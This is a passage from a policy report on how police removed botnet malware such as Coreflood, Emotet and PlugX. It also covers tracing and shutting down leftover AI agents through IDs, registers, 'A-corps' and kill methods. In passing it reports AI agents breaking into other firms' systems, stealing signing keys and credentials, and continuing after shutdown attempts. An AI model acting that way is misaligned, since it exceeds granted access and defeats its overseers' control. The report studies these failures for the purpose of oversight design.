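Coreflood recorded what people typed so that its operators could steal from their bank accounts. The Department of Justice believed the malware had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 US authorities sued 13 unidentified operators and seized five command servers and 29 web addresses.

Seizing the servers would not have been enough, because Coreflood kept recording even when no server replied. A federal court in Connecticut let the government run substitute servers that sent infected machines in the United States a command to stop the program. According to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011), the command worked because Coreflood was old and did not check who sent its commands. This method would have failed against Conficker, which used digital signatures.

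The effect lasted only until someone restarted the computer. Coreflood then ran again, contacted the server and received another stop command. WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011) reports that the government promised to keep only the IP address, network port and time of these contacts. Owners could opt out if they wanted Coreflood to keep running. The head of the nonprofit that ran the servers told Krebs on Security (2011) that officials had not wanted to uninstall the program, and called the decision "baby steps".

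Daily contacts from American machines fell by nearly 90% in ten days, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Edgar (2024), in *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices*, describes this as a fall from almost 800,000 infected machines to under 100,000. But the figures count contacts, so they can include the same computer more than once: a computer that restarts three times in a day makes at least three contacts.

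Contacts from abroad fell by more than 75% even though foreign machines received no stop command, so much of the decline must have had other causes. Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade antivirus programs, Microsoft had released a fix that removed it, and internet providers were warning their customers. The stop command did give victims more time for repairs. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers and could repair them without rushing to prevent further theft.

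The FBI also offered to remove Coreflood from the computers of victims who signed a consent form. Krebs on Security reports that by June, 24 victims had signed, the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands, and none of the 24 had reported any harm. The 24 were a small share of the hundreds of victims the FBI had notified directly, although some of the others had presumably cleaned their own machines. Home users were harder to ask for consent because the FBI had only their IP addresses.

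The FBI then told the court that it no longer needed the substitute server, which was tying up staff needed for other cases. Without the server, Coreflood would start running again on any machine that still had it. Its operators had lost the web addresses they used to control it, but the machines' owners still had to remove the program.

The legal basis for the stop command was thin. Granick (2011), in *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov't to Kill Zombies*, traces it to a law that lets the government seek injunctions against illegal interception of communications. The law allows a judge to issue a restraining order or "take such other action" as is needed to prevent substantial injury. Prosecutors argued that a stop command was such an action. Granick found no reported decision that cited the provision, and pointed out that Coreflood's operators were unlikely to come to court to dispute the prosecutors'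 argument.

### One warrant for many districts

Prosecutors later turned to search warrants. Until 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure generally allowed a magistrate judge (a federal judge whose duties include handling warrants) to authorise a search only within the judge's own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) says that the Justice Department asked for a change to the rule in 2013. A large botnet might have machines in all 94 federal districts, and the department said that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants was impossible in practice.

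The amended rule took effect on 1 December 2016. It lets one judge issue a warrant for remote searches across the country. To get one, investigators must be looking into a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the federal hacking law, which covers damage to computers, and the computers must be in five or more districts and have been damaged "without authorization". The law's definition of damage includes tampering that makes data or software less trustworthy, so prosecutors treat an infection as damage even if the computer still works. A separate part of the amendment covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

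The Justice Department presented the botnet provision as a change of venue. Its *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments* described the provision as a way to identify a single court that could hear an application. The judges and lawyers who drafted the rule expected it to do more. A department affidavit in a later botnet case quotes their remark that investigators could remotely install software on a large number of victims' computers under one warrant. The drafters left the courts to decide whether such warrants would satisfy the Constitution.

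The FBI used the rule against Kelihos, a botnet whose machines passed instructions directly to one another, as some Conficker machines could. The FBI fed the botnet new routing information, which spread until infected machines contacted only an FBI sinkhole. This cut the criminals off from the machines but left the malware on them.

### Emotet and the Exchange servers

Emotet spread through spam email and then installed other malware, including ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In 2017 it disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million. In January 2021 police in several countries gained control of some of its servers. One police force replaced an Emotet update with its own file, and infected machines around the world downloaded it as usual.

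According to the Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), the police file changed the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers. Infected machines then contacted police servers, and the criminals could no longer reach them. Police also distributed a module that uninstalled Emotet on a set date, 25 April 2021. The delay probably gave organisations time to look for other malware first. Because the date was built in, removal did not depend on police keeping a server running, whereas removing Coreflood had.

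Neither step removed ransomware or password-stealing programs that Emotet had already installed. The file reached only machines that were switched on and contacted a server that police had altered. About 2,000 American computers had received it by 19 February, out of more than 45,000 that seemed to be infected.

The FBI itself did not send the file, but it sought warrants "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court decided that the FBI and the foreign police were acting together.

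In April 2021 the FBI went further and connected to the infected machines itself. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had exploited previously unknown flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, and other hackers soon copied them. The hackers installed web shells, small programs that let an outsider control a server through a web address. The attacks may have affected at least 60,000 Microsoft customers.

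The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency spent March warning server owners, but a scan on March 31 still found web shells on their servers. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents and [Proposed] Order* (2021) gives the FBI's reason for acting without the owners. The FBI expected most of the remaining victims to do nothing, because the files had unusual names and were hard to find, or because the victims lacked the skill to remove them.

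Under a warrant, the FBI planned to open each web shell with its password, copy it as evidence and send a one-line command to delete it. It had tested the command on its own server and described the method to an outside expert. The warrant did not cover repairs, so a server remained vulnerable if its owner had not installed Microsoft's fix. Edgar quotes the legal scholar James Dempsey, who thought the government had "crossed a Rubicon" by entering the computers of people it did not suspect of wrongdoing.

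In early 2024 the FBI announced that it had also removed malware from hundreds of home and office routers, including old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Deleting the malware left those routers as vulnerable to infection as before.

### PlugX after its operators lost the server

PlugX is the closest of these cases to a leftover agent. It is a spying tool that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used for over a decade, mainly against governments, companies and dissidents. One version copies itself to any USB stick plugged into an infected computer, and from there to other computers. Aimé and Meslay say in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that its makers used this feature to reach computers kept off the internet.

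The worm spread far beyond any plausible list of targets. *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* reports outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Every copy tried to contact the same IP address, which the worm's makers had written into the program.

In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia, where Aimé and Meslay worked, acquired that address for $7, according to The Record. Sekoia expected a few thousand victims, but between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted its server every day. Over six months, more than 2.5 million did so, from more than 170 countries.

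The operators no longer controlled the server, but their worm was still spreading and awaiting commands. Acquiring the server's address cost seven dollars. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports Sekoia's warning that anyone who owned the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send any command to the infected machines.

Sekoia found that it could remove the worm either by sending the malware's own self-delete command or by running a new program on each machine, which would also clean any USB drive plugged in at the time. Either would mean changing strangers' computers in countries with different laws, so Sekoia left the choice to national authorities. It called this "sovereign disinfection" and built a portal for the governments that took part.

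France acted first, and its police had control of the server by July 2024. France offered Sekoia's removal tool to other countries through Europol, the EU's police agency. In little more than a week, the operation had cleaned machines at about a hundred organisations in France and five other European countries, according to SC Magazine's *Joint France-Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections*.

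The FBI obtained its first warrant on 28 August 2024 from a court in Pennsylvania, and eight more followed because each lasted only 14 days. The Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* for the ninth describes what happened when an infected machine called in:

1. The server in French hands asked the machine for its IP address.
2. If the address appeared to be in the United States, the server sent the self-delete command.
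3. PlugX deleted the files it had created and the settings that started it with Windows.
4. It wrote a temporary script and stopped running.
5. The script deleted the program, its folder and finally the script itself.

The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

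| Operation | What police sent | Where it went | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | A stop command, plus an uninstall command for 24 consenting victims | US machines that called a substitute server | The program, on machines nobody had cleaned |
| Emotet, 2021 | A file that cut off the criminals, and a timed uninstaller | Machines worldwide that called an altered server | Other malware that Emotet had installed |
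| Exchange, 2021 | A delete command for each web shell | Listed servers in the US | Unrepaired flaws and any other malware |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | The worm's own self-delete command | Machines in countries that chose to act | Infected USB sticks, offline machines and infections in other countries |

### What the PlugX command could not reach

A command sent over the internet cannot reach a computer that is never online, and PlugX was designed to infect such computers. Self-deletion also leaves the worm on any infected USB stick, which can reinfect the computer when the owner plugs it back in. Sekoia's second method could have cleaned sticks that were plugged in, but police would have had to run their own program on a stranger's computer and change files on the stranger's drives. The countries that took part mostly used the simpler self-deletion command, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global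 Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. This left more of the worm behind but lowered the risk of damage, which seems a reasonable choice when the owner has not agreed to either method.

Sekoia reported that operations in ten countries had sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 IP addresses by late December 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*. These counts average almost 11 commands per address, but they do not show what share of the infections police removed. Some addresses probably belonged to offices with many infected machines, while others may have belonged to a single machine that kept getting reinfected.

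At least 45,000 IP addresses in the United States had contacted the server since September 2023, more than ten times the number of computers and networks that the FBI says it cleaned. But a home connection can change its address many times in 15 months, so the FBI may have reached far more than a tenth of the infected machines. It did not reach them all. In December it told the court that "numerous" computers in the country were still infected, and the operation ended a few weeks later.

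The FBI tested the self-delete command before using it and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. But the FBI was judging its own method, and a laboratory cannot reproduce every old or badly maintained computer infected with the worm. Similarly, a mine's self-destruct mechanism may work better on a test range than in a war. The Coreflood removals went smoothly, but they involved only 24 victims, all of whom knew in advance that the command would be sent.

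Removal can also destroy evidence. A company that learns PlugX was on its network will want to know what the hackers took, but the self-delete command erases the files the malware created. In the Exchange case, the FBI copied each web shell before deleting it. The PlugX warrant covered deletion but did not authorise the FBI to copy anything else from the machine.

### Consent and notice

The Coreflood consent forms show that the FBI can ask owners for permission before removing malware when the victims are organisations it can identify. But asking is slow and does not reach most households. Prosecutors have since stopped requiring consent, mainly on the grounds that owners do not know about the infection or cannot fix it.

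Police legally justify removing malware from private computers by treating it as something a criminal used to commit a crime, which they can seize with a warrant wherever they find it. This stretches the word "seize", because police who seize a gun take it away and keep it, whereas the PlugX command destroyed the malware on the victim's computer.

Scholars disagree about whether police need a warrant. Zeitlin (2015), in *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that they often do not. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures, but Zeitlin reasons that a computer's owner has no property interest in malware, so removing it takes nothing from them, and that sending a command is a search only if it returns information to the police. *Government Hacking*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, concludes that hacking by the government is inherently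 a search. The PlugX operation would be a borderline case even under Zeitlin's test, because the server requested each machine's IP address. The FBI obtained warrants anyway, which is the safer course.

Courts have said little about police removal of malware. The judge in the Coreflood case accepted that letting the program run would expose owners to "a loss of privacy and an increased risk of further computer intrusions", in a passage quoted by York University. Several courts examined an earlier FBI operation that used one warrant to hack the computers of people who visited a site for child abuse images. They found the warrant invalid under the old Rule 41, but generally let prosecutors use the evidence because the FBI had acted in good faith.

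Courts issued those rulings because defendants challenged the warrant. A malware removal rarely leads to a trial, since the hackers are usually abroad, and the computer's owner may not learn of it until afterward. The judge therefore hears only from the government. Granick noted in 2011 that an owner whose computer went offline because of the Coreflood order might seek redress, but only after the damage had occurred.

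Edgar, a former privacy official on the National Security Staff, supports removing malware but objects to using criminal warrants to do it. A judge deciding probable cause considers whether the malware is likely to be on the machines, but does not have to consider whether the removal command is safe. Edgar also fears that prosecutors could use the same theory against other software that a future law makes illegal, such as encrypted messaging. He wants Congress to pass a law that covers only hijacked devices, forbids copying other data, lets judges seek independent technical advice, and requires the government to report what went wrong.

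The first part of this argument is stronger. The FBI has tested its commands and described the tests to judges, but Rule 41 does not require either step, and a law could require both. The concern about encrypted messaging is more remote, because the botnet part of the rule applies only to computers that have suffered unauthorised damage. To use it against software that owners installed themselves, the government would first have to get the rule changed.

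Notifying owners is the weakest part of the current system. The rule requires "reasonable efforts" to inform them. For PlugX, the FBI published an announcement and asked internet providers to pass on a notice to customers. Providers in several countries seem to have done little with similar information about Conficker, so many owners may never have heard that the FBI had accessed their computers.

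The FBI also asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025, so the first owners could have waited more than four months. It argued that publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. That argument was not very convincing by then, because Sekoia had described the worm and its weakness at a conference in April 2024, the press had reported the French operation in July, and the hackers had lost the server. The hackers might still have found a way to intercept the machines' traffic, but notifying individual owners would have revealed little that wasn't already public.

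### Machines in other countries

In the Coreflood case, the government sent the stop command only to American machines and gave foreign police the IP addresses of infected machines in their countries. In the Emotet case, police in one country put the file on a server, and infected computers downloaded it whatever country they were in. This protected more people, but some governments may have had no say in what happened to computers on their territory.

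If every police force removed malware from computers abroad, a country could find foreign officers deleting files inside its hospitals or ministries, with no evidence except the officers' word that the files were malware. People abroad may also have less legal protection. Bercovitz (2021), in *Law Enforcement Hacking*, urges American courts to extend the Fourth Amendment to foreigners living abroad whose computers US investigators search remotely.

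Sekoia's approach respected each country's right to decide, provided that police could tell where a machine was. An IP address shows this only roughly. An employee's computer in Brazil whose traffic passes through an American company's network may appear to be in the United States, and could receive a command that no Brazilian authority has approved.

Letting each country decide whether to remove the malware also leaves some machines infected. The worm had connected from more than 170 countries, but Sekoia reported removals in ten. Some governments may have had no law that allowed removal, and others may have had more urgent work. Sekoia had already found the infected addresses and made removal easy, so the low take-up suggests that technical help is not enough when no authority has a duty to act. A machine left infected in one country can also spread the worm to another through a USB stick.

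### Whether these powers would cover an AI agent

PlugX was unusually easy to remove. It contacted a single address, ran commands from whoever controlled that address, and had a built-in command to delete itself. An AI agent may have none of these features. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's developer can cut off its access without touching the computer. If it runs on downloaded weights, police would probably have to find and get into each machine, as the FBI did with the Exchange servers, and they might not have the password.

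The warrant rule would also cover some leftover agents but not others. The invoice agent from the start of this report runs on its own company's systems with permission that nobody has withdrawn, so it has not caused damage "without authorization". Agents that break into other people's machines, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, come much closer to meeting that condition. Police could use the nationwide warrant if the machines were in at least five districts, and an ordinary warrant if they were all in the same district.

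Intent could be another obstacle. The Emotet and PlugX affidavits rely on the part of section 1030(a)(5) that punishes someone who knowingly transmits code and intentionally causes damage. Other parts cover reckless or accidental damage, but only after someone has intentionally broken into a computer. The warrant rule requires police to be investigating an offence under this section, and it is unclear whether anyone has committed one if an agent breaks into a computer months after the agent's owner has died.

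Injunctions like those used against Coreflood have similar limits. The laws behind them cover illegal interception and certain frauds. A bill introduced in the 2021–22 Congress would have added hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. It would still not have covered an agent that damages nothing. An ownerless agent that only uses up a host's computing power and holds working passwords may involve no crime, in which case police would have to wait until it did harm.

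## Tracing an agent to the person responsible

Police removed PlugX from thousands of computers without finding its makers, because they only had to reach the infected machines. A law that makes deployers shut down their own agents is harder to enforce, because the enforcer must know who the deployer is. A company that finds a stranger's agent on its systems may have only an IP address and a log of what the agent did. It can block the address, but the agent may come back from another. Hugging Face spent days in this position in July before it learned that its intruders came from OpenAI.

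### What an identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for AI that work much like an aircraft's tail number, which leads investigators to the aircraft's maintenance and accident records. Each ID combines an identifier, a unique string of characters, with information about the system that carries it. Every instance, roughly one chat session or one run of an agent for a particular user, would get its own ID. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently.

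One proposal is for an AI instance's ID to include or link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. The links between instances would be especially useful for orphaned sub-agents, because whoever found one could trace it to its parent. But users can easily avoid these links, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new session, which creates a new instance with no recorded parent.

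The company that runs the agent for its users would normally issue the ID and send it with each request. Suppose an agent that recommends films starts flooding discussion forums with messages. Each forum reports the ID to the company, which sees several complaints about the same agent, investigates and shuts it down. Without a shared ID, each forum could cancel the agent's access and block its address, but the agent could move to other forums. The scheme depends on the company reading its complaints, and Chan and colleagues accept that some companies might not respond. A legal duty to respond to complaints would help.

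The ID doesn't have to show the user's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone has good reason to ask, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. The paper doesn't specify who could ask or on what grounds. These records would have to be kept after the agent stops, because a victim might not find a scheduled script until months after the agent that wrote it stopped.

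The value of an agent ID depends largely on how careful its issuer is. The same paper describes TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than sites without the certificate. An agent ID from a careless issuer could similarly do more harm than good.

### How a website would check it

Browsers and automated programs already send websites a line of text, called a user agent string, that names the software making the request, but anyone can put a false name there. An agent's ID therefore has to resist fraud. Ordinary web encryption keeps the ID from being changed on its way to the website, and the issuer's digital signature prevents anyone from inventing one in another company's name. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent, the signature also has to cover what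 the agent sends.

HTTP Message Signatures, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), can link a web request to the company behind the agent that sent it. The company keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs part of each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Bot-detection companies have begun using Web Bot Auth, a scheme built on this standard, according to *FP-Agent* (2026).

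A website can use a valid signature to identify which company to contact, but not necessarily which of that company's customers set the agent to work. The company can usually find the customer in its logs. The signature is misleading if someone has stolen the key, as agents did with one of OpenAI's signing keys in July. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key also doesn't prove who is operating an agent or what code it runs, and proposes a blockchain-based system to prove both.

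The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how companies should identify their agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to adapt existing login and permission standards. One of these, SCIM, lets an organisation create, update and revoke identities across many systems, so a company could use it to remove a retired agent's accounts from all of them at once.

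The NIST paper came out in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). That month NIST also launched a broader programme. The National Law Review wrote in *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) that it might become the most consequential federal initiative yet for autonomous AI. In October NIST published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

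NIST's project would at first cover only agents inside organisations and leave "external agents from untrusted sources" for later. That is a sensible place to start, because a company controls both its agents and the systems they use. The project would help the company that forgot its invoice agent, but not a host that finds a stranger's agent on its servers.

Other standards bodies are working on different parts of the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. But *AI Identity* (2026), published in April, found no technical standard covering every stage at which a person or an agent hands authority to another agent. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according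 to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### How many agents identify themselves

Few of the best-known agents made themselves easy to identify at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* examined 30 widely used products:

| What the public documentation showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No stated practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
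| A stable user agent string and published IP addresses | 7 |
| Web traffic that looks like a person using Chrome | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each request | 1 |

Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. These counts come from public documents and correspondence with companies, not from tests, so some agents may identify themselves in ways their makers never described. The figures are also almost a year old. But the Index covers popular products from established companies, and agents that people build themselves may well identify themselves less often.

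Some companies have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites may block agents that identify themselves. The Index reports that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

Even a visitor's honest name can point to the wrong company. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique markers on test websites to identify which visitors supplied content to AI chatbots. Bravebot, which belongs to a search company, collected the content that reached Claude, so the website's log would not have named Claude's developer. The study looked at chatbots fetching pages, but an agent that relies on another company's search or browsing service could also appear in logs under that company's name.

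### Refusing agents that have no identifier

Chan and colleagues suggest that websites ask for an ID only where an agent could do serious harm, such as before it makes a large payment or places phone calls, and limit how fast unidentified agents can use other services. Such a limit would slow down an agent that sends thousands of requests, but someone browsing by hand would hardly notice it.

A bank could apply this rule fairly easily, because it already checks who its customers are. Most websites would first have to work out which visitors are agents. According to *FP-Agent*, many browsing agents look just like people if a site checks only the IP address and user agent string, and some can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. A site that cannot tell agents from people must either ask everyone to identify themselves or let unidentified agents in.

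Requiring everyone to have an ID for their agents would be a serious loss of privacy. Even an ID without a name could reveal a lot about a person if websites compared records of what that person's agent did, as advertisers do with cookies. A government could also force the issuer to hand over names, which whistleblowers have good reason to fear. These risks are a strong argument for requiring IDs only in a few high-risk settings.

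No company issues IDs for agents that people run themselves on downloaded weights. Without IDs, these people could lose access to services or have to switch to a commercial product. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites security certificates. That would keep costs down, but Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, not who the applicant is. Checking a legal identity takes more work, so small deployers would probably have to pay more for an ID that is useful to a victim.

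Identifiers are also least likely to help with the agents that are hardest to trace. A criminal can leave the ID off, borrow one or steal one. Someone who lends an ID risks their reputation if the agent misbehaves, but a stolen ID could get an innocent person accused. Investigators should therefore treat an ID as a lead and look for other evidence. IDs would be most useful for forgotten agents, whose deployers would probably be glad to hear about them.

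### Registers of agents and their owners

A register can help a company trace its own agents to the people responsible without any new technology. It would list each agent's named owner, its purpose, the accounts and keys it uses, and when someone must next approve it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's credentials be narrow in scope, limited in time and impossible for the agent to transfer. Deployers should check the agent again when its underlying model changes. When an agent outlasts the session in which a user authorised it, the organisation needs a policy on whether the agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh approval.

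In the case of the invoice agent, the company would search the register for everything in the employee's name when that person left. A manager would then have, say, two weeks to take over the agent or retire it. If nobody responded, its credentials would expire. Expiry is the safer default for most agents, because someone who depends on one will notice that it has stopped. It is riskier for an agent that runs payroll or watches for intruders, so the company should assign such agents a backup owner in advance.

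Regular re-approval also catches agents whose owners have stayed but forgotten about them. But busy managers may approve everything on the list. Asking the owner what the agent did in the past month would make this harder, since an owner who can't answer probably isn't supervising it.

A register also misses any agent that nobody entered, much as OpenAI overlooked a running checkpoint in July. Companies can find some of these agents by comparing the register with records that agents create anyway, such as active keys, cloud bills and charges for model use. If a key appears on a bill but not in the register, the company should assign it an owner or cancel it.

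Registers are less useful when agents cross company boundaries. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. Organisations that share a platform could require one another to keep registers and answer queries about them. On the open internet, someone harmed by an agent would not know whose register to check.

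### What a host's records would reveal

The victim may still be able to follow other clues, most of which lead to a company that holds an account record.

| Clue | Who holds the record | Where it leads | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Internet provider or cloud company | The account using that address at the time | Several customers may share an address, or it may have changed hands |
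| Login token | The service that issued it | A user account on that service | It does not connect the agent's activity on other services |
| Key for a hosted model | The model's developer | The account that pays for the model | An agent on downloaded weights has no such key |
| Rented server | The host | The customer who rents it | The customer may have used a false name or someone else's account |

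Banks in the United States must verify who their customers are. If cloud companies had to do the same, an investigator with an IP address and a court order could often get the customer's real name. This would be particularly useful when a small firm has closed and left an agent running on a prepaid server, because the host would have a person to contact.

The check would identify whoever rented the computer, who may not be the person who set up the agent. The customer could be a software company that runs agents for thousands of clients, and it would need good records to identify the right one. If the agent had broken into the account, as OpenAI's agents did with a storage account in July, the check would identify another victim. If the agent runs on someone's home computer, there is no cloud host to ask.

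Identity checks would also burden every customer in order to trace a few agents. A host could check only customers who rent a lot of computing power or leave programs running for long periods, but a leftover agent that uses a hosted model may need very little computing power of its own.

### The problem of counting agents

These records depend on people agreeing on what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows why this is difficult with an imaginary case set in 2030. A man asks Claude to speed up his home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out several small Qwen models, while Alexa and an outside mapping service also take part. Three months later the FBI arrives, because something in this group used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running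 the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

The 17 copies could count as one agent because they share a model and a goal, or as 17 because each has its own task and memory. Counting by model would group millions of unrelated users together. It would also fail when an agent changed models, and a long-running agent can eventually have its model, instructions and memories all replaced. Chan and colleagues deal with this by issuing many IDs and linking them. Under their definition, even asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. That is precise enough for an investigator, but a plaintiff could hardly sue thousands of short-lived instances.

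Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean connecting an AI's action to a human who may be responsible for it. "Thick" identification means picking out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise it directly. They argue that the law needs both because an owner cannot watch every decision an agent makes. Similarly, an employer may be liable for what an employee does, but the law also punishes the employee.

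Many legal scholars reject the second task and think the law should only divide responsibility among people. For leftover agents, thin identification is more urgent, because a host that wants an agent stopped needs to find a person who can stop it. The host can do this without knowing how many agents are involved.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to meet both needs with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. This would be a legal entity, like a company, that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

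1. A person registers an A-corp and discloses that they own it. A later sale takes effect only when the new owner is on record.
2. The owner gives a managing AI a private key, and a public register lists the matching public key.
3. The managing AI issues limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
4. Each agent signs what it does, and the bank or website it deals with checks the signature and the permission against the register.
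5. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner.

In the home internet case, the law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as the act of one A-corp, so no one would have to count the models involved. This would be harsh on an owner whose key was stolen, unless the law made an exception.

The proposal relies on incentives to make the group behave as one agent. AI agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A managing AI that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals could lose everything, so it should choose its agents carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The argument is mostly an analogy with ordinary companies, supported by an online simulation in which language models respond to legal penalties. It is less convincing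 for agents that can steal what they need, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to register voluntarily, so they want the law eventually to require an A-corp for agents that deal with the public and to penalize businesses that don't check credentials. To protect privacy, the business would see only that the credential was valid, much as a shop accepts a card without investigating its holder. A lighter version would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. That would spare a hobbyist the cost of registering and funding a company just to run one agent.

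### What dissolving an A-corp would stop

A dissolved A-corp could no longer own property or make contracts, and any business that checked the register would reject its credentials. Arbel and colleagues consider this a real shutdown even if a copy of the model's weights is still stored somewhere, because an agent without an A-corp would struggle to buy the computing power it needs.

That comparison holds only if nobody runs the weights. Dissolving the A-corp could leave in place much of what makes a leftover agent dangerous. It would not switch off a program on the owner's computer or on a server that someone has already paid for. It also would not delete scheduled jobs, cancel stolen passwords or close accounts at services that never check the register.

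Closing an A-corp could also leave nobody to pay for the cleanup. Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the company, and they could take the money out as dividends before closing it. Courts can sometimes hold owners personally liable, for example when a company never had enough money to cover its likely debts, but the victim would have to sue and win. A better rule would prevent an owner from dissolving an A-corp until they have shown that the agents have stopped, the keys no longer work and enough money remains to remove what is left.

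## Stopping an agent and everything it started

Tracing an agent to its owner does not stop it, and the agent may be running in several places at once. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) ran into this problem with much simpler programs, as Shoch and Hupp describe in *The "Worm" Programs* (1982).

The laboratory had more than 100 computers on one network, and many of them were idle at night. Shoch and Hupp wrote programs called worms to use the idle machines. A worm consisted of several segments, each on a different machine. To add a segment, the worm queried machines one at a time and copied itself to the first idle one. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and found a replacement.

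One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm took it over and crashed it again. The researchers suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted, so that no new segment could start properly and the surviving ones kept looking for more machines. The researchers could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some machines were in locked rooms.

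The program had a built-in emergency stop. A separate control program sent a message across the network telling every segment to stop, and they all did. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to go to each one.

The stop message worked because Shoch and Hupp had added it before they needed it, and because every surviving segment could receive it and was programmed to obey it. They later wrote a "worm watcher", which logged each segment's activity and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew beyond set limits. After the early trials, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

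### Five ways to stop an agent

An AI agent depends on more outside services than a PARC worm did, so people have more ways to stop it, but each method leaves something that can keep running.

| Method | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End the process | The controlling program | Tools already at work, sub-agents, and anything set to restart the program |
| Refuse model access | The model's next decision | Scripts that don't use a model, and agents that can switch to another one |
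| Revoke credentials | Requests to services that check whether the credential is still valid | Access through other credentials or through temporary passes already issued |
| Cut the network | Contact with other machines | Work on the machine itself, and copies elsewhere |
| Freeze funds | New purchases | Anything prepaid or charged to someone else |

Ending an agent's process may not stop all its actions. Most agents run on a framework, a ready-made controlling program with functions for pausing a run, cancelling it or limiting its time. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, and none reliably prevented further actions after a run had paused, been cancelled or timed out. A framework may stop waiting for a tool without stopping the tool, so an operator can cancel a run and the agent's email may still go out. While one action waits for a person's approval, another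 in the same step may also go ahead, as happened in 215 of 1,200 test runs with live models.

Khan proposes routing every outside action through a separate gate. The gate blocked all the failures found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. But it can't block actions that bypass it, so whoever installs it has to close every other route to the outside world.

Refusing model access can stop far more than the agent that caused concern. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic did not fully restore public access to Fable 5 until 1 July, 19 days after the order. Agents that relied on those models would have lost access even if nobody had complained about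 them. A developer can instead refuse a single customer's key, but this still cuts off every agent that uses the key.

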